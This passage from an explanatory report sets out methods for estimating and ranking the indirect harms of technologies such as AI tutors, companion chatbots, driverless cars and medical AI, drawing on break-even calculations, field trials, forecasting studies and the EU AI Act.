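In the first row, 0.3 is the share of air deaths that happen in crashes with survivors, the only ones in which a seat could help. The 0.75 is the fall in a child's risk, from 1.25 times the average passenger's to 0.5 times. In the second row, 1.5 allows for a fuller car than usual, and 0.294 for parents being safer drivers than average, because they are sober, about 30 years old and mostly on motorways. Dividing the benefit by the net harm gives

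0.405 ÷ (12.9 − 5.4) = 5.4%

So if more than about one family in nineteen (about 5%) drove instead, the rule would kill more people than it saved. This break-even share depends on the inputs. With 200 extra miles of driving for each boarding instead of 300, it is about 13%. If parents drove no more safely than anyone else, it is about 1%. Newman and colleagues thought the break-even share was unlikely to exceed 15% and was probably between 5% and 10%.

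The paper didn't estimate how many families would drive. In 1995, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, had used an economic model to estimate that about 20% would. That was well above the break-even share, and the model estimated a net increase of 82 deaths over ten years.

The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) reached a similar result with newer figures. An extra ticket would raise the cost of a typical family's trip by 45%. The agency assumed that a third of families would drive rather than fly on trips under 500 miles, and that 5% would on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Overall, about 14% of families would switch, and they would drive 6.4 billion extra miles over ten years. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, that would result in 72 deaths.

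By then flying had become so safe that there was little left for the seats to prevent. The agency found only three infants in 32 years whom a seat would have saved, and none in the last 17. It expected the rule to save at most one child every ten to fifteen years. If road deaths rise in step with the number of families who drive, the break-even share in these newer figures is about 0.2%:

14.2% ÷ 72 = 0.2%

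### Objections to the aircraft-seat forecast

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, disagreed with the FAA. Newman and colleagues report that the board thought the 1995 estimates of how many families would drive were too high. It put the rule on its list of "most wanted" safety improvements. The American Academy of Pediatrics also supported a rule, and said that no data showed parents would switch to cars.

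Other supporters argued that airlines could spare parents the full price by offering cheap infant fares, giving away seats on emptier flights, or spreading the cost over all tickets. The FAA replied that planes were already 83% full on average, so most families would have to buy a seat.

The critics had a point about the FAA's percentages, which were assumptions. The agency reasoned that because 95% of trips under 500 miles are by road, a third of flying families could easily switch. But families who fly 400 miles have already decided not to drive, perhaps because they are in a hurry, so they may be harder to persuade to drive than the average traveller.

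With the 2003 inputs, this criticism could change the answer, because the rule would save lives on balance if only 3% of families drove. With the 2011 inputs, it would change the answer only if the FAA's estimate were about seventy times too high. The NTSB also accepted that seats could have saved only three infants since 1980, so the two agencies' disagreement was about how parents would behave.

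The United States never adopted the rule, so no families switched to cars because of it, and nobody can tell whether the forecast was right. Researchers can still test its assumption that people who avoid flying will drive instead. After the attacks of September 2001, Americans flew much less. If many of them drove instead, deaths should have risen more on long-distance roads than on local streets. But even a clear rise would only show how frightened people behave, not how many parents would drive 600 miles to save the price of a toddler's ticket.

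A closer test would compare how often families fly and drive in the months before and after a child's second birthday, when parents have to start buying a seat anyway. Some parents probably hurry to take a trip while the child still flies free, so the comparison should leave out the few weeks on either side of the birthday.

### A break-even sum for an AI skin check

Suppose a health service offers a million adults an AI app that judges photographs of moles, and the app is right about every photograph. It will find some cases of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, earlier than a doctor would have. But some users may be reassured by the app and skip their yearly skin examination, where a doctor also looks at places they rarely photograph, such as their backs.

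All the numbers here are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

| Input | Assumed value | Where a real figure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found early each year only because of the app | 150 | A pilot in some areas and not others |
| Users who now have a yearly skin examination | 200,000 | Appointment records |
| Melanomas that doctors find early in rarely photographed places | 15 per 10,000 examinations | Clinic notes on where each melanoma was |

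If all 200,000 people stopped going, doctors would miss the chance to find 300 melanomas early (20 × 15). The break-even share is therefore

150 ÷ 300 = 50%

This calculation assumes that an early diagnosis is worth the same whoever makes it, and that people who skip examinations have the same risk as those who keep going. If mostly low-risk people skipped them, a larger share could do so before the app's harm outweighed its benefit.

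The two medical figures most need checking. If the app found only 75 extra melanomas and doctors found 30 per 10,000 examinations, the break-even share would fall to 12.5%. If the app found 300 and doctors found 10 per 10,000, it would be 150%, so the harm couldn't cancel the benefit even if everybody stopped going to the doctor. Clinic notes would narrow this range with little effort, before anyone tries to predict what users will do.

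Asking users whether they would skip an examination is a weak way to find the share who would, because people may not do what they say. Newman and colleagues made the same objection to surveying parents about air fares. A pilot could count missed appointments instead, and with a break-even share of 50%, the count wouldn't have to be very precise.

A share below 50% would not make the harm acceptable. If 25% of people stopped going, the app would still find more melanomas than it caused people to miss, but it would lose half its benefit. Each year 75 people would learn late about a melanoma that a doctor would have caught, and most of them would not be people the app had helped.

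## Small trials that imitate wide use

Small trials, such as the pilot of the AI skin check, give a few people a system that everyone may later use, and measure outcomes outside the system's stated goal. Researchers can sometimes run such a trial before the system exists by imitating it. Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, imitated a driverless car by lending people a chauffeur.

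### A week with a chauffeur

Driverless cars may lead people to drive more, because they mind time in the car less when they can work or sleep, and because they can send the empty car on errands. Earlier computer models had predicted increases in driving from 4% to 90%. The modellers had to assume how people would behave, since nobody had observed it.

Harb and colleagues gave 13 car owners in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service to use within one week. The chauffeur drove the participant's own car, and the participant still paid for fuel and parking. Participants could also send the car out without them, for example to fetch a meal or a friend. The researchers tracked participants' travel that week and in the weeks before and after.

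Total driving in the chauffeur week was 83% higher than the average of the other two weeks. One retiree had warned the researchers that she would make a poor subject because she hardly left her neighbourhood, but her total more than tripled. She first put this down to novelty, but also said she had wanted to make some of the longer trips for a while and hadn't wanted to drive herself.

Harb, Malik and colleagues repeated the exercise with 43 households around Sacramento, nine of which had the chauffeur for two weeks (*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, 2022).

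| Change with a chauffeur | All trips | Leaving out trips with only the chauffeur in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | +60% | +33% |
| Trips by any means of travel | +25% | +3% |
| Trips of more than 20 miles | +75% | +50% |

Participants made only 3% more trips themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. But they travelled further, and they sent the car out with only the chauffeur on board, which accounted for just under half of the extra miles. On most of those miles, the chauffeur was going to pick somebody up or returning home. People who worked in central Sacramento, where parking is scarce and expensive, often sent the car home after it dropped them off. Trips on public transport fell by 71%, although only nine households had been using it.

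Some of this extra travel was a benefit. Driving rose most among retired people, by 121%, and several of them said they could now go out at night. One participant with a disability had relied on public transport for every journey, and the chauffeur halved a one-hour commute. The empty miles are easier to count as a harm because they add traffic, though they also save someone time.

The result also bears on how many lives driverless cars would save. Suppose they halve deaths per mile, the more cautious of the two assumptions in the estimate of lost organ donors. With 60% more miles, deaths would fall by only 20%:

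1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8

Extra driving would cancel the whole benefit only if deaths per mile fell by less than 37.5%. This calculation somewhat overstates deaths, because an empty car has no passengers who could die in a crash.

### How good was the imitation?

When Harb and colleagues asked the first 13 participants whether the week had closely replicated life with a self-driving car, five agreed and six disagreed. The main problem was that the chauffeur was a person, so some participants felt guilty about handing over their dirty laundry, and one in Sacramento cancelled a late-night outing because she wanted her driver early the next morning. People also had to book their 60 hours in advance. In Sacramento, 70% said they would have used the car more if it had driven itself.

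Other weaknesses probably made the increase look too large. About a third of the Sacramento participants admitted moving activities into the chauffeur week. The researchers invited 862 households to find 50 willing ones, and cancelled the experiment for the last seven when the pandemic began. Of the participants, 88% had a university degree, compared with 29% in the region, and two-thirds said they couldn't wait for driverless cars.

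The researchers could check some of this. If people had saved up trips for the chauffeur, they should have travelled less in the surrounding weeks, but those weeks looked much like an ordinary week from a 2018 travel survey. With only 43 households, the comparison could easily miss a modest shift. The increase was still 47% after the researchers left out every trip over 25 miles, in case people were treating themselves. Six of the nine households that had the chauffeur for a second week drove less in it. Novelty wearing off may explain some of that drop, but the researchers traced most of it to one-off outings such as a trip to San Francisco.

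So the direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is uncertain within a wide range. The experiments also imitated a household-owned car. Companies have so far offered fully driverless cars mainly as taxis, and a taxi passenger has no reason to send the car home. Harb and colleagues cite a simulation in which people made the same trips as before and a shared fleet added only about 10% to the miles driven, as cars moved between passengers.

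### An exam without the AI

When the system already exists, researchers don't need a stand-in, but they still have to choose the right outcome to measure. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two AI tutors on about 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Both used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. "GPT Base" worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" followed instructions that teachers had helped write and gave hints without revealing the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. A third group had only their notes and textbook.

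*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a trial with four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised with the kind of help randomly assigned to their class, then took an exam without help.

| Compared with notes and textbook | Practice problems solved | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | About the same |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have called both versions a success. The researchers found the harm by taking the AI away and testing the students again. They knew to do this because practice is meant to build a skill, and software that does the work may remove the practice. An analyst using a dependency list would also have identified practice as something the software might remove.

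The redesigned tutor, GPT Tutor, kept the gain in practice and largely removed the loss in the exam. But it did not make students better at mathematics than a textbook did, so practice scores were a misleading measure of learning even with this version.

It is less clear that GPT Base was working as intended. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students simply asked it for the answer, and that it was right only 51% of the time. Some of the lost marks may therefore have come from students copying its mistakes, which would be harm from an AI that failed. But a flawless version would give students even less reason to work a problem out. Today's models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, so repeating the trial with one of them would help show how much of the harm came from wrong answers and how much from students not working problems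 out themselves.

The trial was also short, and students took each exam right after practising, so it can't show whether the gap grows over a year or shrinks as they learn to use the tool more sensibly. Because everyone in a class got the same version, chance differences between classes affect the results more than they would if the 1,000 students had been assigned individually.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

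Loneliness is the obvious outcome to measure beyond a companion chatbot's stated goal. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of a chatbot and to different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, how much participants socialised with other people, how emotionally dependent they became on the chatbot, and whether their use became a problem.

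The assigned version made no significant difference to any of these. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use the chatbot more. The trial couldn't show which, because the researchers did not randomise how much anyone used it. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't show whether having one is better or worse than not having one.

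A later trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues included such a group. According to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, 296 new university students spent two weeks chatting with a highly supportive chatbot, chatting with a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry. Chatting with a fellow student did more to relieve loneliness than chatting with the chatbot. This matters if people use chatbots in place of human company, but the researchers assigned students to the groups, so the trial doesn't show how often people do so on their own.

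The largest experiment lasted four weeks and included more than 12,000 French adults. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the study, which came from CESifo, an economic research network in Munich. It found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier even though they feel better about the conversation. A company that measured only how much users liked each conversation would have missed this harm and recorded an improvement.

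Fang and colleagues may have found no effect partly because their trial had fewer participants. A trial of similar design with twelve times as many people can detect effects about 3.5 times smaller (√12 ≈ 3.5). The two experiments also compared different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

### Harms that appear only when many people use a system

In all these trials, people outside the trial carried on as before. The chauffeurs drove on roads that were not yet crowded with other people's empty cars. If most households owned a self-driving car, traffic would get worse and people might give up some of the extra trips, so the 60% figure could be too high even if the chauffeurs imitated the cars perfectly. Similarly, a student who chats with an AI in the evening still has friends who don't. If most students on the corridor did, one who never used a chatbot would have fewer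 people to talk to.

When a system harms people who don't use it, the usual comparison between users and non-users makes the system look better than it is, because the non-users do worse than they would have without it.

Economists' remedy is to randomise the share of people in each area who get the system. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this method to study a French programme that helped young, educated people find work. They worried that the programme might only help its clients get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly selected that share of job seekers in each market to get help.

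After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those outside it. An ordinary trial would have ended with that result. But Crépon and colleagues found that the advantage faded, and that it arose partly because the programme made eligible job seekers who got no help less likely to find stable work. These losses were greatest in weak labour markets and where educated workers competed mainly with each other. The programme had very little net benefit.

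Suppose an AI system writes excellent job applications, and researchers give it to a different share of job seekers in each of several similar towns.

| Share with the AI | Users who find a job | Non-users who find a job | All job seekers who find a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40% | 40% |
| 25% | 51% | 37% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 48% | 34% | 41% |
| 75% | 45% | 31% | 41.5% |
| 100% | 42% | – | 42% |

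In every town with both groups, users do 14 percentage points better than non-users. A trial in any one of these towns would report that figure, and its organisers might expect the same gain for everyone. Comparing towns gives a different answer:

- benefit if everyone has the AI: 42 − 40 = 2 points
- effect on non-users when half the town has it: 34 − 40 = −6 points

Most of the apparent benefit consists of jobs that users took from non-users. Researchers could find the 2 points by comparing only the towns at 0% and 100%. They need the towns in between to see who loses, and whether the loss grows steadily or jumps once the share of users passes a certain level, as delays do when a road fills up.

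The method needs many areas, because chance differences between towns now matter as much as differences between people. It can also be expensive. A chauffeur cost the Sacramento study about $2,500 per household per week, so supplying a town of 10,000 households would cost $25 million a week. Software is much cheaper to supply, but it is hard to keep a town at 0% when residents can download a rival product. Some harms also cross town borders. If applicants compete for remote jobs across the country, the AI will hurt people in the 0% towns too, and the comparison will understate the damage. Researchers should therefore randomly assign shares to the groups within which people compete or depend on one another, which may be schools, hospitals or professions.

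When researchers can't randomise the share of people who use a technology, a small trial can still provide data for a model. Harb and colleagues suggest using their chauffeur data this way. Planners could replace their guesses about empty trips with measurements, then use a traffic model to estimate the congestion.

### Experiments on technology that doesn't exist yet

*The science fiction science method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) argues that behavioural scientists should routinely run controlled experiments on future technologies. It borrows the novelist Frederik Pohl's idea that good science fiction foresees the traffic jam and not just the car. The chauffeur experiments partly meet this standard, since they measured the trips that would cause the jam, though not the jam itself.

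The cheapest such experiment asks people to read a description of the technology and say what they would do. Others use mock apps or virtual reality, or have a person secretly control the machine. In one study, participants worked for a robot boss while experimenters watched through cameras and made its decisions. A more realistic imitation leaves less to the participants' imagination, but it may also push them towards the experimenters' idea of the future.

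Even a vivid experiment can mislead. Participants may not act as real users will, and the product may turn out differently. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about nanotechnology that would sharpen their minds, but nanotechnology didn't develop that way. Society can also change, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

To limit these problems, Rahwan and colleagues recommend waiting until a technology is reasonably mature. They measure maturity with NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1, where scientists have observed only the basic principles, to 9, where the technology works in its intended setting. They suggest waiting for at least level 4, a small-scale prototype. They also advise studying effects that appear quickly and technologies that change society moderately. AI as a whole is too disruptive for that,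 so they would test narrower uses. One of their examples is software that detects lies in everyday messages, which might make people quicker to accuse each other. That would be an indirect harm, because it could happen even if the software were always right.

The minimum of 4 is a rule of thumb. Rahwan and colleagues have no data showing that experiments above it predict better than experiments below it, and Fröhling and colleagues deliberately went below it when they had simulated agents consider the assisted-dying app, which they placed at level 2. The advice about quick effects also makes slow harms easy to miss. Organ donations kept rising for seven years after states repealed their helmet laws, far longer than any laboratory session. A fast measure can sometimes stand in for a slow harm, as the exams in Turkey did, but a test of what people fail to learn in an afternoon doesn't directly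 measure whether they lose a skill after ten years.

Rahwan and colleagues point out that their experiments on driverless cars, which collected more than 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, informed policy recommendations. This shows that such work can influence policy, but not that its predictions are accurate. They say it remains to be seen how well these methods work, and they warn researchers not to give officials a false sense of precision. For privately owned driverless cars, an honest summary of the chauffeur experiments might be a range from a 44% increase, the Sacramento result excluding trips that left the region, to the 83% increase in the first experiment, with a note that both figures describe only volunteers on today's roads.

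## Deciding which candidate harms deserve action

A dependency list and a futures wheel can leave an analyst with dozens of possible harms, far too many to test in trials. The analyst has to rank them before deciding which to act on.

### Ranking a long list

The ranking needs a probability for each harm, the number of people it would affect, how badly it would affect each of them, and how long it would last before somebody put it right. Multiplying these gives the expected harm:

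expected harm = probability × people affected each year × harm to each person × years until corrected

The last term measures how hard the harm is to reverse. A fault that managers can fix in a month scores low even if it affects many people, while a lost skill that takes ten years to rebuild scores high. The analyst then compares the result with the direct benefit.

Suppose a breast-screening programme examines 100,000 women a year and matches the Swedish trial, so that AI raises the number of cancers found from 500 to 640. Three of the dependencies on the list could each cause readers to miss some of those 640 cancers. The figures below are assumptions.

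- Newly qualified readers handle a quarter of the mammograms, which include 160 of the cancers. Because of weaker training, they miss 5% of these, or 8 a year.
- One reader in twenty is weak, and nobody notices without a second reader for comparison. That reader misses 20% of 32 cancers, or 6.4 a year.
- A new version of the AI is worse than the old one and causes readers to miss 5% of all 640 cancers, or 32 a year.

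The brackets show the range for the least certain input in each row.

| Harm | Probability | Cancers missed a year if it happens | Years until corrected | Expected cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker training | 30% | 8 (2–16) | 5 | 12 (3–24) |
| Weak reader goes unnoticed | 50% | 6.4 (3.2–12.8) | 2 | 6.4 (3.2–12.8) |
| Worse AI version goes unnoticed | 10% | 32 | 1 (0.5–6) | 3.2 (1.6–19.2) |

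On the central estimates, training ranks first and the worse AI version last. But if nobody noticed the worse version for six years, it would rank first, having overtaken training at just under four. The programme can cheaply catch a worse version sooner by testing each new version on stored mammograms from several thousand women whose cancers doctors have already confirmed.

The analyst can leave an uncertain input as a guess if no plausible value of it would change what the programme does.

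Over five years the AI would find 700 more cancers. If weaker training were certain to happen and as bad as the worst case in the table, it would cause readers to miss 80. Even if three-quarters of the extra cancers would never have caused trouble, the remaining 175 would outnumber the 80 missed. So none of these harms is a reason to give up the AI, though each may justify a safeguard.

Multiplying a harm's probability by its size gives a 1% chance of missing 1,000 cancers the same score as the certainty of missing ten. Many people would worry more about the first, so an analyst should list possible disasters separately. Some harms also can't be measured in missed cancers. More disputed cases, for example, take up radiologists' time, and converting hours into missed cancers is a value judgement that the managers should make openly.

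### How well people predict effects

Most of the numbers in such a table come from somebody's judgement. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement by asking people to predict the results of experiments.

In one experiment, nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, with 18 different kinds of payment or encouragement. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, showed 208 academics the results for three of these and asked them to predict the other 15. The average prediction correlated at 0.77 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect match, and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Averaging even five people's predictions helped a great deal. Senior academics and those who had worked on the topic did no better than the rest. Online workers were worse at predicting the scores, but their average ranking of the 15 was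 better than the academics'.

Forecasters did much worse in a 2021 study by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, who tested 53 programmes of messages and small rewards on 61,293 members of a gym chain. Collins's *Megastudy scepticism* (2022) reports that behavioural practitioners, public health academics and laypeople all predicted effects about ten times too large. They also failed to predict which programmes would work best. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022) also reports "no robust correlations" between predictions and results.

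Collins accepts that the predictions were far too high but thinks it is too early to conclude that people can't rank such programmes. Each forecaster saw only three of the 53, and some groups supplied just five predictions per programme. Most of the differences between the programmes' effects were also too small for the study to detect. In a later study of 22 messages promoting vaccination, forecasters predicted the result for every message. Laypeople's predictions correlated with the results at 0.6, while those of the scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with the results.

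An analyst should show forecasters the whole list of harms, give them a few measured results from similar cases, and average the answers of at least five people, without giving more weight to confident people. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. More confident forecasters were less accurate. On average, people overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger.

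Experts are also poor at judging whether a result will hold elsewhere. In *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) repeated their experiment with changes. The results varied less across demographic groups than experts had expected, and the experts' forecasts were not very informative. So a radiologist's feeling that the Swedish results would or wouldn't hold in Spain is weak evidence.

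### Forecasts by language models

Language models can make these predictions too. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, found that GPT-4 also did well on studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended. It did less well on 606 effects from very large studies like the gym one. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than either alone.

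Newer models do better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave several models the plans for economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome normally varies between people. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Most of the models also estimated their uncertainty well. The ranges they gave an 80% chance of containing the result did contain it roughly 75% to 83% of the time.

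Other tests from 2026 are less encouraging. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could imitate individual participants in two vaccination trials. In Sweden, a payment had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, but four models trained on related studies predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. After training on a fifth of the trial's own participants, the models produced realistic vaccination rates, but their estimates of the treatments' effects were no more accurate than assuming no effect.

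The two results don't necessarily conflict. Batistoni and colleagues had GPT-4o and small open models play one person at a time, while Vivalt asked newer models for the effect directly. Nobody has yet separated the influence of these two differences. The vaccination trials also provided only eight comparisons, several of them imprecise because of chance.

Models may be worst at predicting what people do, which matters for indirect harms. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small, older models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate change. The errors were larger for actions than for beliefs or support for policies. Belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11 among the real participants but at 0.39 among one model's imitations, so that model overstated how much people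 act on their beliefs. An analyst who asked it whether worried radiologists would practise without AI might get too hopeful an answer.

### Do the tests cover side effects?

Some forecasting questions cover side effects, but only those that researchers had already thought to measure. Vivalt's questions include secondary outcomes and effects on particular groups as well as main results. But few of the measured effects were negative after she coded outcomes so that higher values were better. The accuracy figures therefore mostly describe forecasts of improvements and of small changes.

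Harms to one group may be harder to predict than average effects. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, they reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on something else, such as a person's age. Predictions of harms that arise between people have been tested even less. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated small groups discussing foreign policy. The simulated effects went in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons, but these discussions are far simpler than a labour market.

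An error that is small in standard deviations can also be large for a rare harm. If half of all people experience an outcome, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points. If only 1% do, it is about 0.5 points:

0.053 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.005

A forecast could then be off by half the total number of cases and still look accurate. Models may make smaller errors on rare outcomes, but analysts should check that they do before relying on the overall figure.

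### Five choices

Once an organisation knows which harms matter most, it can accept a harm, offset it elsewhere, change the design, or stage or delay the release.

Accepting a harm makes sense when it is small compared with the benefit and any remedy would be a greater burden than the harm. The organisation should record its estimate of the harm and the figure that would change its decision. Otherwise, it soon becomes hard to tell whether the organisation accepted the harm or forgot about it.

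Offsetting means leaving the system as it is and repairing the damage elsewhere. A screening programme could set aside sessions in which trainees read mammograms without AI. A country with fewer organ donors from crashes could help more hospitals recover organs after a donor's heart stops.

Changing the design is better when the harm comes from a feature that the benefit doesn't need. The Turkish school tutor that gave hints instead of answers is an example. This won't always work, since no change to a driverless car's design could prevent crashes and still maintain the supply of donor organs from them.

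A staged release makes sense when only real use can show how large a harm will be. If a health service starts using a system in a few regions, it can compare them with the others and stop before the harm spreads. However, people in the later regions wait longer for the benefit, and a release in only a few regions may miss a harm that appears only when nearly everyone uses the system.

Delay has the biggest downside, because everybody goes without the benefit in the meantime. It is most justified when the possible harm is severe and hard to undo, and when somebody will use the time to find out more. Britain put off chickenpox vaccination for sixteen years largely because of a shingles forecast that proved far too high.

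### When offsetting beats withholding

Offsetting is better than withholding a system if the cost of the offset, plus any harm it fails to prevent, is less than the benefit people would give up. This is often true because an indirect harm tends to be smaller than the benefit, and there is usually more than one way to replace what people have lost.

If American states had repealed their motorcycle helmet laws, about eight more riders would have died for each organ donor gained. The states could instead have made up for the donors lost under those laws by increasing donation from everyone else by about 2.5%. Even an expensive campaign to do so would have been better than letting hundreds of riders die.

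But the offset only helps if someone carries it out. The hospital that saves money on reading mammograms may not be the one that trains radiologists, and a promise that another department will pay for training is easy to break. One safeguard is to fund the offset before the release. Even then, it may not help the people who are harmed. For example, a campaign that produces more heart donors the following year doesn't help a patient who dies waiting for a heart this year.

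Whether a harm can be undone can change whether it deserves action. Suppose a system brings 10 units of benefit a year for 20 years, with a 20% chance that it also causes 15 units of harm a year. The developer can release it now and learn within a year whether it is harmful, or first spend a year on a small, safe trial that would show the same thing.

| Expected benefit minus harm | Harm stops if the system is withdrawn | Harm continues for 20 years regardless |
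|---|---|---|
| Release now | 159 | 140 |
| Wait a year, then release only if safe | 152 | 152 |

If withdrawing the system stops the harm, releasing now is better, because a mistake causes only one bad year. But if the harm would continue after withdrawal, waiting is better, even though releasing now still does more good than harm on average. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value." Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something from it. If the year of waiting provided no answer and the developer released the system anyway, the result would be 133, worse than releasing at once.

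Switching off software doesn't undo the changes people have made in response to it. If a good chatbot has emptied an online forum, switching off the chatbot won't bring the experts back. Nor will switching off a hospital's AI bring back its last experienced trainers if they have retired. When judging reversibility, an analyst should ask how long it would take people to return to the old way, and whether anyone would still know how. Sometimes a cheap measure can preserve the ability to return, such as having a few hospitals continue with two human readers.

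### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore it since 2 August 2026.

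Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also search systematically for other risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health and economic security. If a chatbot worked well but left millions of people lonelier, that harm could therefore qualify as a systemic risk. But a systemic risk has to be large and come from the model's most advanced capabilities, so many indirect harms fall outside the definition.

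The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. The EU postponed these rules in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to wanting technical standards ready first. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

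Once the high-risk rules apply, some organisations will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. These are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They will have to name the groups the system is likely to affect and the harms each might suffer, which is close to a dependency list. But the duty covers only Annex III uses, so it wouldn't normally apply to a hospital that buys breast-screening software.

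Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to consider foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. This duty covers only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. If accurate hiring software leaves junior recruiters with no chance to learn the job, for example, the remedy is probably a training scheme outside the software, so the developer could comply fully with the Act without considering this indirect harm.

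### What if nobody can know the total effect?

A philosophical objection to any attempt to decide which harms deserve action is that people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of what they do. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, which seems a good deed, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Ordinary actions also affect who meets whom and which children are born, and those children affect others for centuries. Lenman argues that if the right choice is the one with the best total consequences, people have almost no idea which choice is right.

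A breast-screening programme certainly has remote effects. Changing one woman's appointment may change which bus she catches, and eventually who is alive in 2300. A ranking of three ways to miss cancers doesn't include these effects.

Hilary Greaves's "Cluelessness" (2016) gives the strongest reply. For effects like the missed bus, we have no more reason to expect a tyrant from one choice than from the other. For every story in which the new appointment leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which the old appointment does. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, even though the actual effects won't, so we can choose based on the foreseeable effects. It is like choosing between two lottery tickets with the same odds when one comes with a free coffee.

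Greaves doesn't think this reply always works. Sometimes there are good reasons to expect large, distant effects in each direction and no good way to weigh them against each other, which Greaves calls "complex" cluelessness. For example, driverless cars might increase pollution by encouraging people to live further from cities, or reduce it by persuading them to share vehicles. These are specific arguments about how people behave, so there is no reason to assume that the effects cancel out.

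That part of the objection still holds, so an analyst can rarely prove that a widely used AI system is good for the world overall, however carefully they rank its harms. It is just as hard to prove that withholding the system would be good overall, so the objection doesn't favour caution either.

Lenman's argument is a much weaker objection to narrower decisions. Lenman was arguing against the theory that only total consequences matter, and most people also believe they shouldn't carelessly harm others in foreseeable ways. A hospital that knows its trainees are losing practice has a reason to arrange more, whatever the effects centuries from now. For larger decisions, the analyst can state how many years and which effects the estimate covers, and separately list the big effects whose direction nobody knows.

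## Watching for indirect harms after release

An estimate made before release is a forecast, so someone has to compare it with what happens once people use the system. This takes preparation, because nobody can record the earlier conditions after the system is released.

Suppose a group of hospitals plans to buy AI for colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines a patient's bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The hospitals could prepare in six steps.

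1. Choose outcomes outside the stated goal. The goal is to find more adenomas with AI, so the hospitals should also track how many their doctors find without it.
2. Record a baseline. A full year is better than a few months, because a seasonal dip can look like an effect of the AI.
3. Stagger the rollout. If half the hospitals, chosen by lot, start a year later, they show what would have happened without AI.
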